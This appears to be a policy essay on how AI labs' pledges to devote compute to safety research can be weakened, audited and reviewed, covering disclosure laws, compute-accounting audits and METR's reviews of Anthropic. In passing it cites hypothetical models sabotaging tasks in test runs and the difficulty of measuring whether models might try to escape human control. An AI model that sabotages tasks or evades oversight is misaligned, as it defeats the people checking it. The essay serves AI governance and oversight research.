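Another change at xAI shows why the reasons matter. The company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and in August it published a final framework without the thresholds. Given that order of events, xAI could have dropped them because it had learned that the tests were a poor guide to danger, or because they had become inconvenient.

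A change log would help outsiders judge a revision. It should give the old and new wording, the reason for the change, who approved it, and the dates of both the decision and its publication, because a lab may have acted on the new terms for months before posting them. It should also record whether any model, released or not, was close to a threshold the lab removed. Companies can do much of this if they want to. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic published its reasoning at length when it removed its promise to pause unilaterally.

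Some companies now have a legal duty to explain changes.

| Rule | What a company must do when it changes its framework | Deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish the modified framework and a justification, if the change is material | 30 days | In force since January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The same | 30 days | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
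| EU code of practice | Give the EU's AI Office the new version, with a change log describing how and why it changed | Five business days | Binds companies that signed it; the European Commission gained the power to fine developers under the AI Act in August 2026 |

The two state laws apply to large developers of the most advanced models, and a federal law or court ruling could still override them. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, the AI Office receives the full framework, while the public gets at most a summary, and only where that helps assess or reduce the risk.

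These duties concern a company's formal safety framework. A lab that announced a reallocation pledge in a blog post could probably drop it without these duties applying. Even a formal policy might fall outside the law. In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in addition to its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. If only the compliance document counts as a company's legal framework, the company can rewrite its other safety policy without having to justify the change.

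A lab that wants people to believe its pledge can therefore put it in the legal framework. Dropping the pledge would then presumably be a material change. California also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether a large developer is complying with its framework, so the lab would take a legal risk by misreporting its safety share.

The state deadlines are still weaker than the sample pledge, which requires notice 60 days before a change. A lab in California can cut a commitment and explain why a month later. The lab also makes the initial decision about whether a change is material, and the law doesn't specify how much evidence a justification must contain.

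### Whether the company did what it promised

A company can also leave a promise's wording unchanged while doing little to carry it out. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out how 16 companies had carried out eight commitments that the White House secured from 2023 onward. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a program to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

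The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 percent, and Apple the lowest, at 13. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, 11 companies got zero and the average was about 17 percent. (The paper also gives 22.9 percent, but that is impossible if 11 companies got zero and none got full marks.)

A zero in this study can mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work and published no evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that companies may have good reasons to keep quiet about security. The companies had promised to report publicly on only one of the eight subjects. So the study shows how little outsiders could confirm more than a year after most of the companies had signed, but not how many promises the companies broke.

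The scores can also be too high. The companies did best on labeling AI-generated audio and images, averaging 92 percent, partly because several made no such products and passed automatically. Similarly, before a reallocation pledge is triggered, a lab can truthfully report full compliance while spending 6 percent.

One indicator is close to the subject of a reallocation pledge. To pass, a company had to have identified a trust and safety team and shown that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. The two scorers initially agreed on 76 percent of all their judgments, and they blamed many of the disagreements on vague commitments. A numerical pledge leaves less room for such disagreements if the lab reports the number.

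### One week at Anthropic

Anthropic has reported the share of its research compute that goes to safety work, even though it has no reallocation pledge. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that share at about 6 percent for 13 to 20 July. The report also covers how much AI research is done by AI and how well the company oversees its agents.

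The figure depends on how the company labels jobs that serve both safety and capabilities. When the share is this small, relabeling a few jobs can change it a lot. If jobs using 3 percent of research compute could be labeled as either, the safety share could be 6 percent or 9 percent.

To interpret the number, outsiders need to know how mixed jobs were counted, how much compute was hard to label, and who or what did the labeling. Anthropic gave details of this kind for its measure of automation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). It drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated the level of automation. If a lab labels compute this way, people should check a sample, because a model that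 mislabels one kind of job will probably do so every time.

One week would not be representative even if the labels were perfect. Suppose safety research uses the same 6 units of compute every week. In a week with a large training run, capability research uses 94 units, so the safety share is 6 percent. In a week without one, capability research uses 44 units, so the safety share is 12 percent.

The July compute figure covers a single week, so it also can't show a trend. The safety share could have been 3 percent or 12 percent six months earlier. Anthropic's automation measure is more informative because it has an earlier reading. Claude was leading about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

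Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, so IT之家 warns against treating safety's share of compute as a direct measure of overall safety effort. This is a fair point, which a lab could address by also reporting safety's share of research labor. But it would be a poor excuse for missing a pledge that the lab itself chose to express in compute.

Anthropic plans to have its embedded outside evaluators check measurements like these. If they repeat the compute measurement every few weeks, the July figure will be a useful baseline.

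### From a log of jobs to a public figure

Dean and Larsen have proposed a way to do this regularly. The company first logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours used, and classifies it as research and development, serving customers, internal use of models, or monitoring. The log also records details such as who ran the job, on which chips and when, and what code or data it used. If an AI agent started a research job, the entry identifies the agent so that a reviewer can trace the work to its source.

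The company then weights the hours by type of chip. AI systems and people sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, counting any mixed projects as capability work. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle, including spare machines and new racks not yet in use.

Some of the compute that serves customers also counts toward capabilities, because a lab can train new models on the resulting conversations. In Dean and Larsen's example, this compute is 2 percent of the lab's total and raises the capabilities share from 64 to 66 percent.

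The company would then publish the allocation, perhaps every two weeks. The report would describe the method, estimate the error, and list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capability research. An outside auditor would then verify the report. Dean and Larsen would start by putting the disclosures in the company's framework under SB 53, and later move them to a channel with more serious liability, such as financial statements.

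The sample of projects is good at catching large misreporting but much weaker against small errors. Suppose a lab reports a safety share of 20 percent when the true share is 15, so that a quarter of its supposed safety compute is really capability work. If projects enter the sample in proportion to the compute they use, seven or eight of the 30 should be mislabeled, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 5,000. If only 2 percent of the compute is mislabeled, the sample will look clean more than half the time. The check also depends on honest descriptions and a complete log.

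*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes that counting rules should be practical and hard to game without discouraging companies from managing risk. The sample pledge allows limited credit for mixed projects in an attempt to balance these aims.

All this is a lot of work, but a lab that keeps its promises has a reason to do it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a verified system lets a company credibly show what share of its compute goes to AI research. Without one, outsiders have no good way to tell that company from a rival that merely makes the same claim.

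### What a 6 percent error could hide

Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough when a company has strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that further auditing measures could limit the error to "~6%", even under significant pressure. They published quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail, so the 6% figure is a rough target for a system nobody has built yet.

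The effect of that error on a pledge depends on what the 6 percent is a share of. It probably means 6 percent of total compute, since the scheme is meant to account for all of a company's chips, but the summary of the auditing proposal doesn't specify. Suppose research uses 68 percent of all compute, as in the proposal's example, and a lab reports that 20 percent of its research compute goes to safety.

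| What the 6 percent is a share of | Possible error in the safety share | Lowest true share behind a report of 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| All the company's compute | 8.8 points | 11.2 percent |
| Research compute | 6 points | 14 percent |
| The reported safety compute | 1.2 points | 18.8 percent |

On either of the first two readings, a lab could cut its safety share from 20 to 15 percent and still report 20 percent without exceeding the audit's allowed error. To rule this out, the audit would have to limit the error to less than 5 percentage points of research compute, or 3.4 percent of all compute. On the last reading, the audit would easily detect the cut.

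Larger changes would be visible on any of these readings. If a lab promised to go from 6 to 40 percent and reported 40, its true share would be at least 31 percent, so it could have fallen well short of its promise but couldn't have stayed at 6. The sample pledge excludes requests for cuts of less than 10 points, and an audit this accurate could just about detect a 10-point cut.

Outsiders can often measure a change in a lab's safety share more accurately than the share itself. If a lab always overstates its share by 5 percentage points, its reported figure will fall from 25% to 20% when the true share falls from 20% to 15%, and the size of the cut will be right. The comparison can mislead if the lab changes its labels at the same time as its research. Whenever it adopts a new counting rule, it should therefore recalculate its earlier figures under that rule, as companies do when they change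 their accounting methods. Publishing more often doesn't correct a label that is wrong in the same way every time, because only random mistakes mostly cancel out over several reports.

### Explanations that explain nothing

A lab can announce a cut and report its share accurately, yet give a reason that doesn't help anyone judge whether the cut was justified. This problem has long existed in company law. Since the 1990s, companies listed in London have had to follow a code of good governance or explain why they don't, a rule known as "comply or explain". For example, a company may let one person be both chair and chief executive if it tells its shareholders why.

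The explanations have often been poor. Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 large British companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the code rose, but companies that departed from it frequently gave standard, uninformative reasons. In 2009, the consultancy RiskMetrics and its partners reviewed listed companies across the European Union for the European Commission and found that the explanations were insufficient for more than 60 percent of departures from the companies' codes.

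These companies were explaining themselves to shareholders, who could vote against the directors. An AI lab faces less pressure when it explains itself to the general public, so if it only has to give "a justification" for a cut, it will probably write something that could be true of any lab at any time, such as "Recent progress has made our safety research more efficient."

The European Commission responded in 2014 by recommending what an explanation should contain. A company should describe how it departed from the code and why, how it reached the decision, when it expects to comply again, and what it is doing instead. A lab could follow the same list:

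> On 3 March our safety board voted four to one to request a cut from 40 to 30 percent. In a three-month trial, projects that lost a quarter of their compute did as well as the others. The dissenting member thought the trial was too short. If reviewers approve, the share returns to 40 percent after six months, and until then the released chips will serve customers.

This could still be false or misleading. But it commits the lab to facts that a reviewer can check, and it shows the reviewer where to look for the best argument against the cut. Asking for contrary evidence is especially useful when the lab may be fooling itself, because someone then has to write down the unwelcome test results too.

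A claim can be specific and still impossible to check. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI model developers. Outsiders could directly verify only about 13 of them (21 percent) from what the companies had released. The study was a small proof of concept with a custom scoring method, so the exact figure may not hold elsewhere. If a lab cuts back a commitment on the grounds that risk is lower, it should at least identify the test, the model version, the number of runs and the result of each run.

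### Secrets and dangerous results

The main objection to disclosure is that the evidence may be valuable to rivals or dangerous to publish. If a lab has found a way to do the same safety research with half the compute, the method might help a competitor train better models. If it tested whether a model could help build a biological weapon, the transcripts might help someone build one.

These concerns are a weak reason not to announce a change, since the lab published the original pledge. They are a slightly stronger reason not to report the safety share, because a rival could combine it with other information to estimate the lab's capability research. But percentages reveal less than absolute amounts, and the lab could publish each figure a month or two late. Anthropic published its July estimate in September, which suggests that at least one leading lab finds this acceptable.

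The usual proposal for disclosing the evidence is graded access. The public would get the decision, the kind of evidence behind it, and a short summary of the results. Reviewers bound by confidentiality would see the test records and internal forecasts, and a few people with security clearance could examine the most dangerous material. The EU code works roughly like this, with developers sending the unredacted framework to the AI Office.

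SB 53 also lets companies protect trade secrets, security or public safety by redacting what they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. A reallocation pledge could also require the lab to deposit its complete evidence with a third party on the day it makes the decision, so that it couldn't improve the record later if someone challenged the cut. Outside assessors should be free to disclose whether their conclusions depend on redacted material, as METR was in its assessment of Anthropic.

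Graded access also makes a lab's silence more informative. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why a seller who can prove a product's quality at no cost will usually do so. If sellers with better-than-average products prove their quality, buyers assume the silent ones are below average. The best of the silent sellers then have a reason to prove theirs too, and this repeats until only the worst stay silent.

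The need for secrecy interrupts this process because disclosing proof can harm the lab. Suppose the strength of a lab's case for a cut is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and outsiders rate a silent lab at the average for silent labs. If disclosure harms the lab as much as losing 30 points of rating would, only labs with a case above 60 will disclose. Outsiders will rate the silent labs at 30, though some of them have a fairly good case. If confidential review reduces the harm to 10 points, every lab with a case above 20 will disclose, and outsiders will rate the silent ones at 10.

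This assumes that the lab has evidence to show, cares what outsiders think, and can't fake the proof. Still, a lab that turns down a confidential review can no longer explain its silence by saying that rivals might read what it discloses.

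## Having outsiders check the developer's reasons

When a lab accepts a confidential review, someone has to decide whether the lab's evidence supports weakening its commitment. Halac and Yared's theory assumes that an audit reveals the truth, but a real reviewer has to infer it from test results and some interviews before a deadline.

### What a reviewer has to ask

Suppose a lab with a 40 percent pledge asks to lower it to 30 percent because its models have become safer. Its newest model tried to sabotage a task in 4 of 100 test runs, down from 8 of 100 for the previous model.

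The reviewer should first check whether the evidence is real by reading the logs of every run, including any that the lab threw out. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, the company's regular account of the dangers its models pose, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a negative answer. METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about risk. Even accurate sabotage counts could mean little, because if both models had the same underlying rate of 6 percent, a gap of at least four runs would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time.

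The evidence also has to be new, so the reviewer needs to know what the lab knew when it made the pledge. The lab could deposit its main forecasts and test results with a third party on the day it signs. If the lab had already forecast that the sabotage rate would fall to 4 percent by now, it chose 40 percent with that in mind, and the result is no reason to change that figure.

Evidence can be real and new but too weak to justify the size of the cut. A reviewer should ask how the lab got from 4 runs in 100 to a share of 30 percent, and what share it would have requested if the count had been 6. If the lab would still have requested 30 percent, it didn't derive that figure from the count.

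Finally, outsiders can ask whether the lab would have accepted the same evidence as a reason to tighten. For example, if sabotage had risen from 4 runs to 8, would the lab have raised its share to 50 percent based on only 100 runs? Nobody can observe that directly, but the lab's records may show how it treated similar evidence before. If it dismissed a worrying result from 100 runs as noise in the spring, it can't consistently treat a reassuring one as proof in the autumn. This is the best check on motivated reasoning because it works even when everyone at the lab is sincere.

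The reviewer should judge the conclusion separately from the reasons for it. METR agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. On the evidence in the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. A lab that reaches the right conclusion by a bad argument is likely to use the argument again, so outsiders need to hear about both the conclusion and the argument. METR also published its original review next to an updated one, so readers can see what was wrong before Anthropic revised the report.

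### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. No pledge depended on it, but METR ran into most of the problems that someone reviewing a cut to a pledge would face.

METR devoted the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people to assessing Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic, which it used mostly to analyze the data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself.

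The comparison period ran from March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were now getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double the pace of that period, though a multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

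METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Reviewers should expect similar claims when a lab cuts its safety researchers' compute, since the lab could argue that researchers who are 12 times faster need less. But an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up can still have to wait for chips, and faster researchers may well need more of them.

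Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to say so, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not.

Redactions removed much less from earlier reviews. METR (2025) judged the redactions in an Anthropic report on sabotage to be justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had no important redactions beyond those it noted in the text. The difference is probably due to the subject, since rivals would want to know how a leading lab speeds up its research. This suggests that the evidence behind a cut in safety compute would also be hard to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what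 the company considers too commercially sensitive to share publicly.

### What a reader can still conclude

A reader can check METR's work on the benchmarks, but a range of 1.1 to 2.9 could mean anything from a slight speed-up to a near tripling. Concluding "about twice, and mostly because of AI" requires evidence that the public can't see. Brinsa quotes METR as acknowledging that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

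The assessment is still much better evidence than Anthropic's word alone. In August, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a great deal, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version of its report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was defensible, but only someone who had read both versions could tell how close a judgment it was.

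The difference matters because Anthropic's scaling policy sets a danger threshold at a doubling of the pace, if AI is plausibly a substantial cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further after reading the November assessment, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her as thinking that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold has been crossed.

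If METR reviewed a cut from 40 to 30 percent on the same terms, the public might learn that the evidence was mostly secret and supported a share between 25 and 35 percent. A reader who trusts METR could then rule out that the lab had invented its reasons, but couldn't tell whether 30 percent was better than 35, and a lab might take advantage of that uncertainty.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic on 27 November for the unredacted assessment. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish the assessment is no reason to withhold it from a committee that will keep it confidential, and asked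 for a copy by 11 December. Anthropic could have an honest reason to refuse again, because a committee may leak, but saying that rivals would read the assessment would no longer be enough of an explanation.

### Choosing the reviewer and the terms

The sample pledge requires outside reviewers to approve a cut but doesn't specify who appoints them, which is a serious gap. Suppose each of three competent reviewers has a one-in-five chance of approving a false claim, and their errors are independent. A lab that can consult all three and show only the most favorable report will get a false claim approved 49 percent of the time. If the pledge names the three in advance and requires a majority, that falls to about 10 percent. If each reviewer also has a one-in-five chance of wrongly rejecting an honest claim, the majority will still approve it 90 percent of the time.

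Shopping for reviewers also weakens the penalty for a failed request. In the worked example, a penalty of 25 was enough to deter a false claim when a single reviewer approved one in five false claims. If the lab can try three reviewers, the penalty needs to be about 95. That figure assumes the reviewers' errors are independent, but in practice they won't be fully independent, because all three reviewers see evidence from the same lab.

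Independent funding is easier to arrange. METR doesn't depend on fees from the labs it reviews, and it announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months (METR, 2026). Developers could also pay into a common fund and let someone else decide how to spend it. Either arrangement is better than a fee that the lab can decline to renew after an unwelcome finding.

The evidence a reviewer needs depends on the question. For its 2025 review, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Existing documents are the most useful for judging a cut, because nobody wrote them to persuade a reviewer. If the minutes show that managers settled on 15 percent in March and asked the safety team for supporting evidence in April, the reviewer has learned more than they probably would from any interview.

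The sample pledge already puts the review before the change. This also makes it easier for the reviewer to refuse a cut, because reversing one is expensive after the lab has moved its chips and reassigned its staff.

Reviewers should also write their own reports, and the lab should be allowed only to redact secrets. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants reviewers to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, not just a verdict. Outsiders can then judge the reviewers too, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones.

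A reviewer's finding can inform people or bind the lab. Informing people works if employees, customers or governments will penalize the lab for ignoring the finding, but their reaction is uncertain. A binding finding doesn't depend on their reaction, but it needs a contract or a law behind it and gives the lab more reason to pressure the reviewer. The sample pledge is binding in a fairly modest way, since reviewers can't order the lab to do anything new, but the lab needs their approval to cut the share.

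### A court that tested the reason

A German case shows how a reviewer whose rulings are binding can test the use of an exception without making the decision itself. Germany's constitution limits federal borrowing but allows more in natural disasters and unusual emergencies beyond the state's control. Parliament used this exception for the pandemic in 2021 and authorized more borrowing than the government needed. In early 2022, a new coalition moved €60 billion of the unused authorization into a fund for climate and energy projects. It argued that the pandemic had held back investment, so the projects would help the economy recover.

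Opposition members of parliament challenged the transfer, and the Federal Constitutional Court struck it down on 15 November 2023. Although the pandemic was plainly an emergency, the Court found that parliament hadn't adequately explained how it had given rise to this borrowing. The Court left lawmakers some freedom to judge which measures would help, but less as the emergency became more distant. It also objected that parliament had used an emergency declared for 2021 to allow borrowing in later years, and had passed the change after the 2021 budget year had ended.

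A reviewer of a safety pledge could do the job without knowing the ideal safety share, just as the judges didn't have to know how much Germany should spend on the climate. Suppose a lab gets approval for a six-month cut because a new method has made it much cheaper to monitor its agents. A year later it cites the same method to shrink its research on deceptive models. The method is real and may have justified the first cut, but it has little to do with the second. The lab has also had plenty of time to prepare its case, so the reviewer should demand a better explanation than before.

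The ruling came nearly 22 months after parliament voted for the transfer, which is longer than the 18-month period of rapid progress in Gan's model. A court can still cancel permission to borrow after that long, but an equally late ruling against an AI developer couldn't recover the 22 months of missed safety research.

### What the existing arrangements would cover

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, has the most detailed published rules on outside review. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must get an external review if the report covers "highly capable" models and its redactions would keep readers from meaningfully assessing its conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, mainly by judging whether AI can replace its researchers or has doubled the pace of progress. A company that estimates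 the pace has risen 1.97-fold can therefore conclude that no review is required. In this case Anthropic had METR review its August report anyway.

The terms of a required review are fairly good. Anthropic picks the reviewers, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who help choose the company's directors. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers see a nearly complete report and comment publicly on its reasoning and redactions. But they receive it only after the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer have approved it, and then have 30 days to review it. Anthropic says it will try to move the outside review ahead of the reviews by the board and the trust.

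None of this directly concerns the safety share, but it could come up indirectly. Anthropic publishes its safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and each Risk Report must discuss changes to the Roadmap and any goals the company missed. If the share were one of those goals, a cut made just after one report might not appear until the next, up to six months later, and the reviewers' comments could take another month. Anthropic also commissions an outside check about once a year, which covers whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether its decisions were right. The board must approve any change to the policy itself after consulting the trust, but no outside review is required.

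Embedded evaluators are a better fit. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can require certain sensitive findings to be redacted. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. In his September essay, Amodei gave embedded evaluators the job of verifying that a company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, which would include a reallocation pledge if Anthropic made one. They would probably notice a cut within weeks and could report it, but they couldn't stop it.

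The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is much vaguer. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the signatories agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by the board, and that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. For now it creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Anthropic describes the audit term as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, which a company could honor without asking them to look at its safety share.

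| Arrangement | Would it cover a cut in the safety share? | What could the reviewers do? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's external review | Only if the share is a Roadmap goal and a review takes place | Publish criticism, probably months later |
| Anthropic's yearly procedural check | Only whether the company followed its own steps | Report a breach of procedure |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Yes, if the share is a safety commitment | Publish findings, subject to redaction |
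| The White House accord | Only if the company asks its auditors to check it | Depends on the company |
| The sample pledge | Always | Block the cut |

### Employees who talk to reviewers

Documents rarely record that a manager wanted a cut because a rival was close, so reviewers also depend on what staff will tell them. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised doubts about how safe it is for staff to talk to reviewers.

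OpenAI announced on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and that the reason given for the dismissal was the manner of those communications. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts.

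Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the details of what the researchers shared, and what they were allowed to share, aren't public. But the effect on other employees may be the same either way. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, an employee who talks to METR next month may not know exactly what they're allowed to share, and the cautious choice is to say less.

Reviewers can be much less likely to learn a lab's reasons if employees are reluctant to talk. Suppose one employee in ten knows that the lab wants to cut back a safety commitment because of a rival, and the reviewers interview fifteen employees at random. If half of those who know would say so, the reviewers have a 54 percent chance of hearing about it. If only a tenth would, the chance falls to 14 percent.

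Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report suspected violations anonymously, the company promises not to retaliate, and it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. These protections are useful, but they suit formal complaints better than an ordinary conversation in which an engineer explains a chart and mentions something confidential, and OpenAI's stated grounds were about confidential information. A pledge should therefore say in writing that staff may show the reviewers anything relevant to a cut, and make the reviewers responsible for keeping it secret. It could also require the lab to tell the reviewers before disciplining anyone over contact with them.

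### Capture, delay and scarce expertise

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some lab staff. Gyges notes that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify many of these people. Anthropic's policy bars external reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or who are related to, living with, or romantically involved with anyone there, but it doesn't mention friends or shared offices.

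METR's record is the best reply to the concern that outside reviewers may be captured. In May it called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it found that the company might have crossed a threshold and told readers how much Anthropic had redacted. A captured reviewer would probably have done none of this. Still, METR agreed in both of its Risk Report reviews that catastrophic risk was low, so Anthropic didn't have to give anything up. It is harder to say what would happen if a reviewer's refusal to agree made a lab lose its lead.

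Gyges is right that a company can withdraw voluntary access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing to a British AI safety institute. But the damage depends on what happens when there is no review. If a lab dismisses its embedded evaluators, it can do as it likes without their scrutiny. Under the sample pledge, a lab that shuts out the reviewers is stuck at 40 percent. This removes the lab's easiest way of threatening the reviewers, though it doesn't make them any more independent.

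Waiting for an outside review would set an honest lab back only slightly. METR needed 78 days, and a lab that waited that long to cut from 40 to 30 percent would lose about six days of capability progress, compared with four or five under the sample pledge's 60 days' notice. Reviewing one cut should also take less time than investigating a whole company's research, especially if the reviewers already work on site.

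Expertise is scarce, but a few reviews wouldn't use much of it. METR's assessment took roughly half a person-year. If six developers each asked for a cut every six months, reviews of that size would occupy about six people full time. Some of the work doesn't need AI specialists. Accountants can check a log of compute, and a statistician can judge whether a randomized trial showed that extra safety compute had stopped helping.

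The shortage is worst for claims that risk has fallen. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and that what companies say about it is mostly too vague to verify or disprove. More reviewers won't fix that. A careful reviewer may have to report that the evidence is inconclusive, and that answer should count as a refusal under the pledge.

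## Judging whether a particular change was justified

Most people who have to judge a change to a pledge work outside the lab and can't read its internal minutes. They have only an announcement, a revised document and perhaps a few published figures. They can still learn a fair amount from these if they first establish what the developer promised, what it changed and when, and what reason it gave.

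### Reconstructing the change

Suppose a lab has pledged a safety share of at least 40 percent. The pledge allows a cut if tests show lower risk or if a trial shows that extra safety compute no longer helps. On 28 May the lab launches a new model. On 10 June it announces that it has cut the share to 25 percent because a new method makes safety research more efficient.

An outsider should take the original wording from an archived copy, because companies sometimes overwrite a published promise with an edited version. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and found nine cases where a company had replaced a file without changing its web address or version label. Two of those replacements changed the substance.

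The company's own account of a revision is an unreliable guide too. Zhu compared successive versions one commitment at a time, looking for changes that mattered, such as a higher threshold or a weaker verb. Even where the company had published an account of the revision, readers couldn't clearly identify 64 percent of these changes from it. Loosenings were harder to spot than tightenings. Only 57 of the 187 loosenings were clearly announced, compared with 26 of the 54 tightenings.

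When the lab made the cut matters more than when it announced it. Suppose the lab later reports an average safety share of 31 percent for April to June. If the share fell from 40 to 25 percent in one step, it must have stayed at 40 percent for the first 40 percent of the quarter. The cut therefore took effect around 7 May, three weeks before the launch and five weeks before the announcement.

The paper describing the new method came out on 20 May, about two weeks after the cut. The lab may well have had the result earlier, but an outsider can now ask it to prove that, which is more useful than asking whether the method sounds promising.

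### What makes a sign informative

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an observation is if the change was justified than if it was opportunistic. A confident announcement has a ratio of about 1 to 1, since honest and opportunistic labs are about equally likely to write one. If opportunistic labs do something three times as often as honest ones, the ratio is 1 to 3. None of the seven tests below settles a case by itself.

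### Testing the reason

The most direct test is whether the pledge named the reason for the change in advance. Drafters don't know which excuse they will want later, so a good list of permitted reasons covers most honest ones and misses many convenient ones. In the example, greater efficiency is not on the list. The test is unfair to a lab that has discovered something nobody foresaw, and too lenient on one whose list includes "changed circumstances". If a pledge has no list, the test can't separate honest cuts from opportunistic ones, because neither kind was named in advance. The missing list may still be a reason to doubt what the lab intended when it signed.

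Outsiders should also ask whether the evidence is new and whether anyone else can check it. Like the regulator in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a lab has to commit before it knows how productive safety research is, so an honest lab will often learn something that changes the right share. An opportunistic lab can usually find a recent result to cite too, but it is more likely to pick one it already had when it signed or one that nobody outside can repeat. This test misleads when a lab has a good reason for secrecy, or when a later experiment changes what an old result means.

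### Testing the cut

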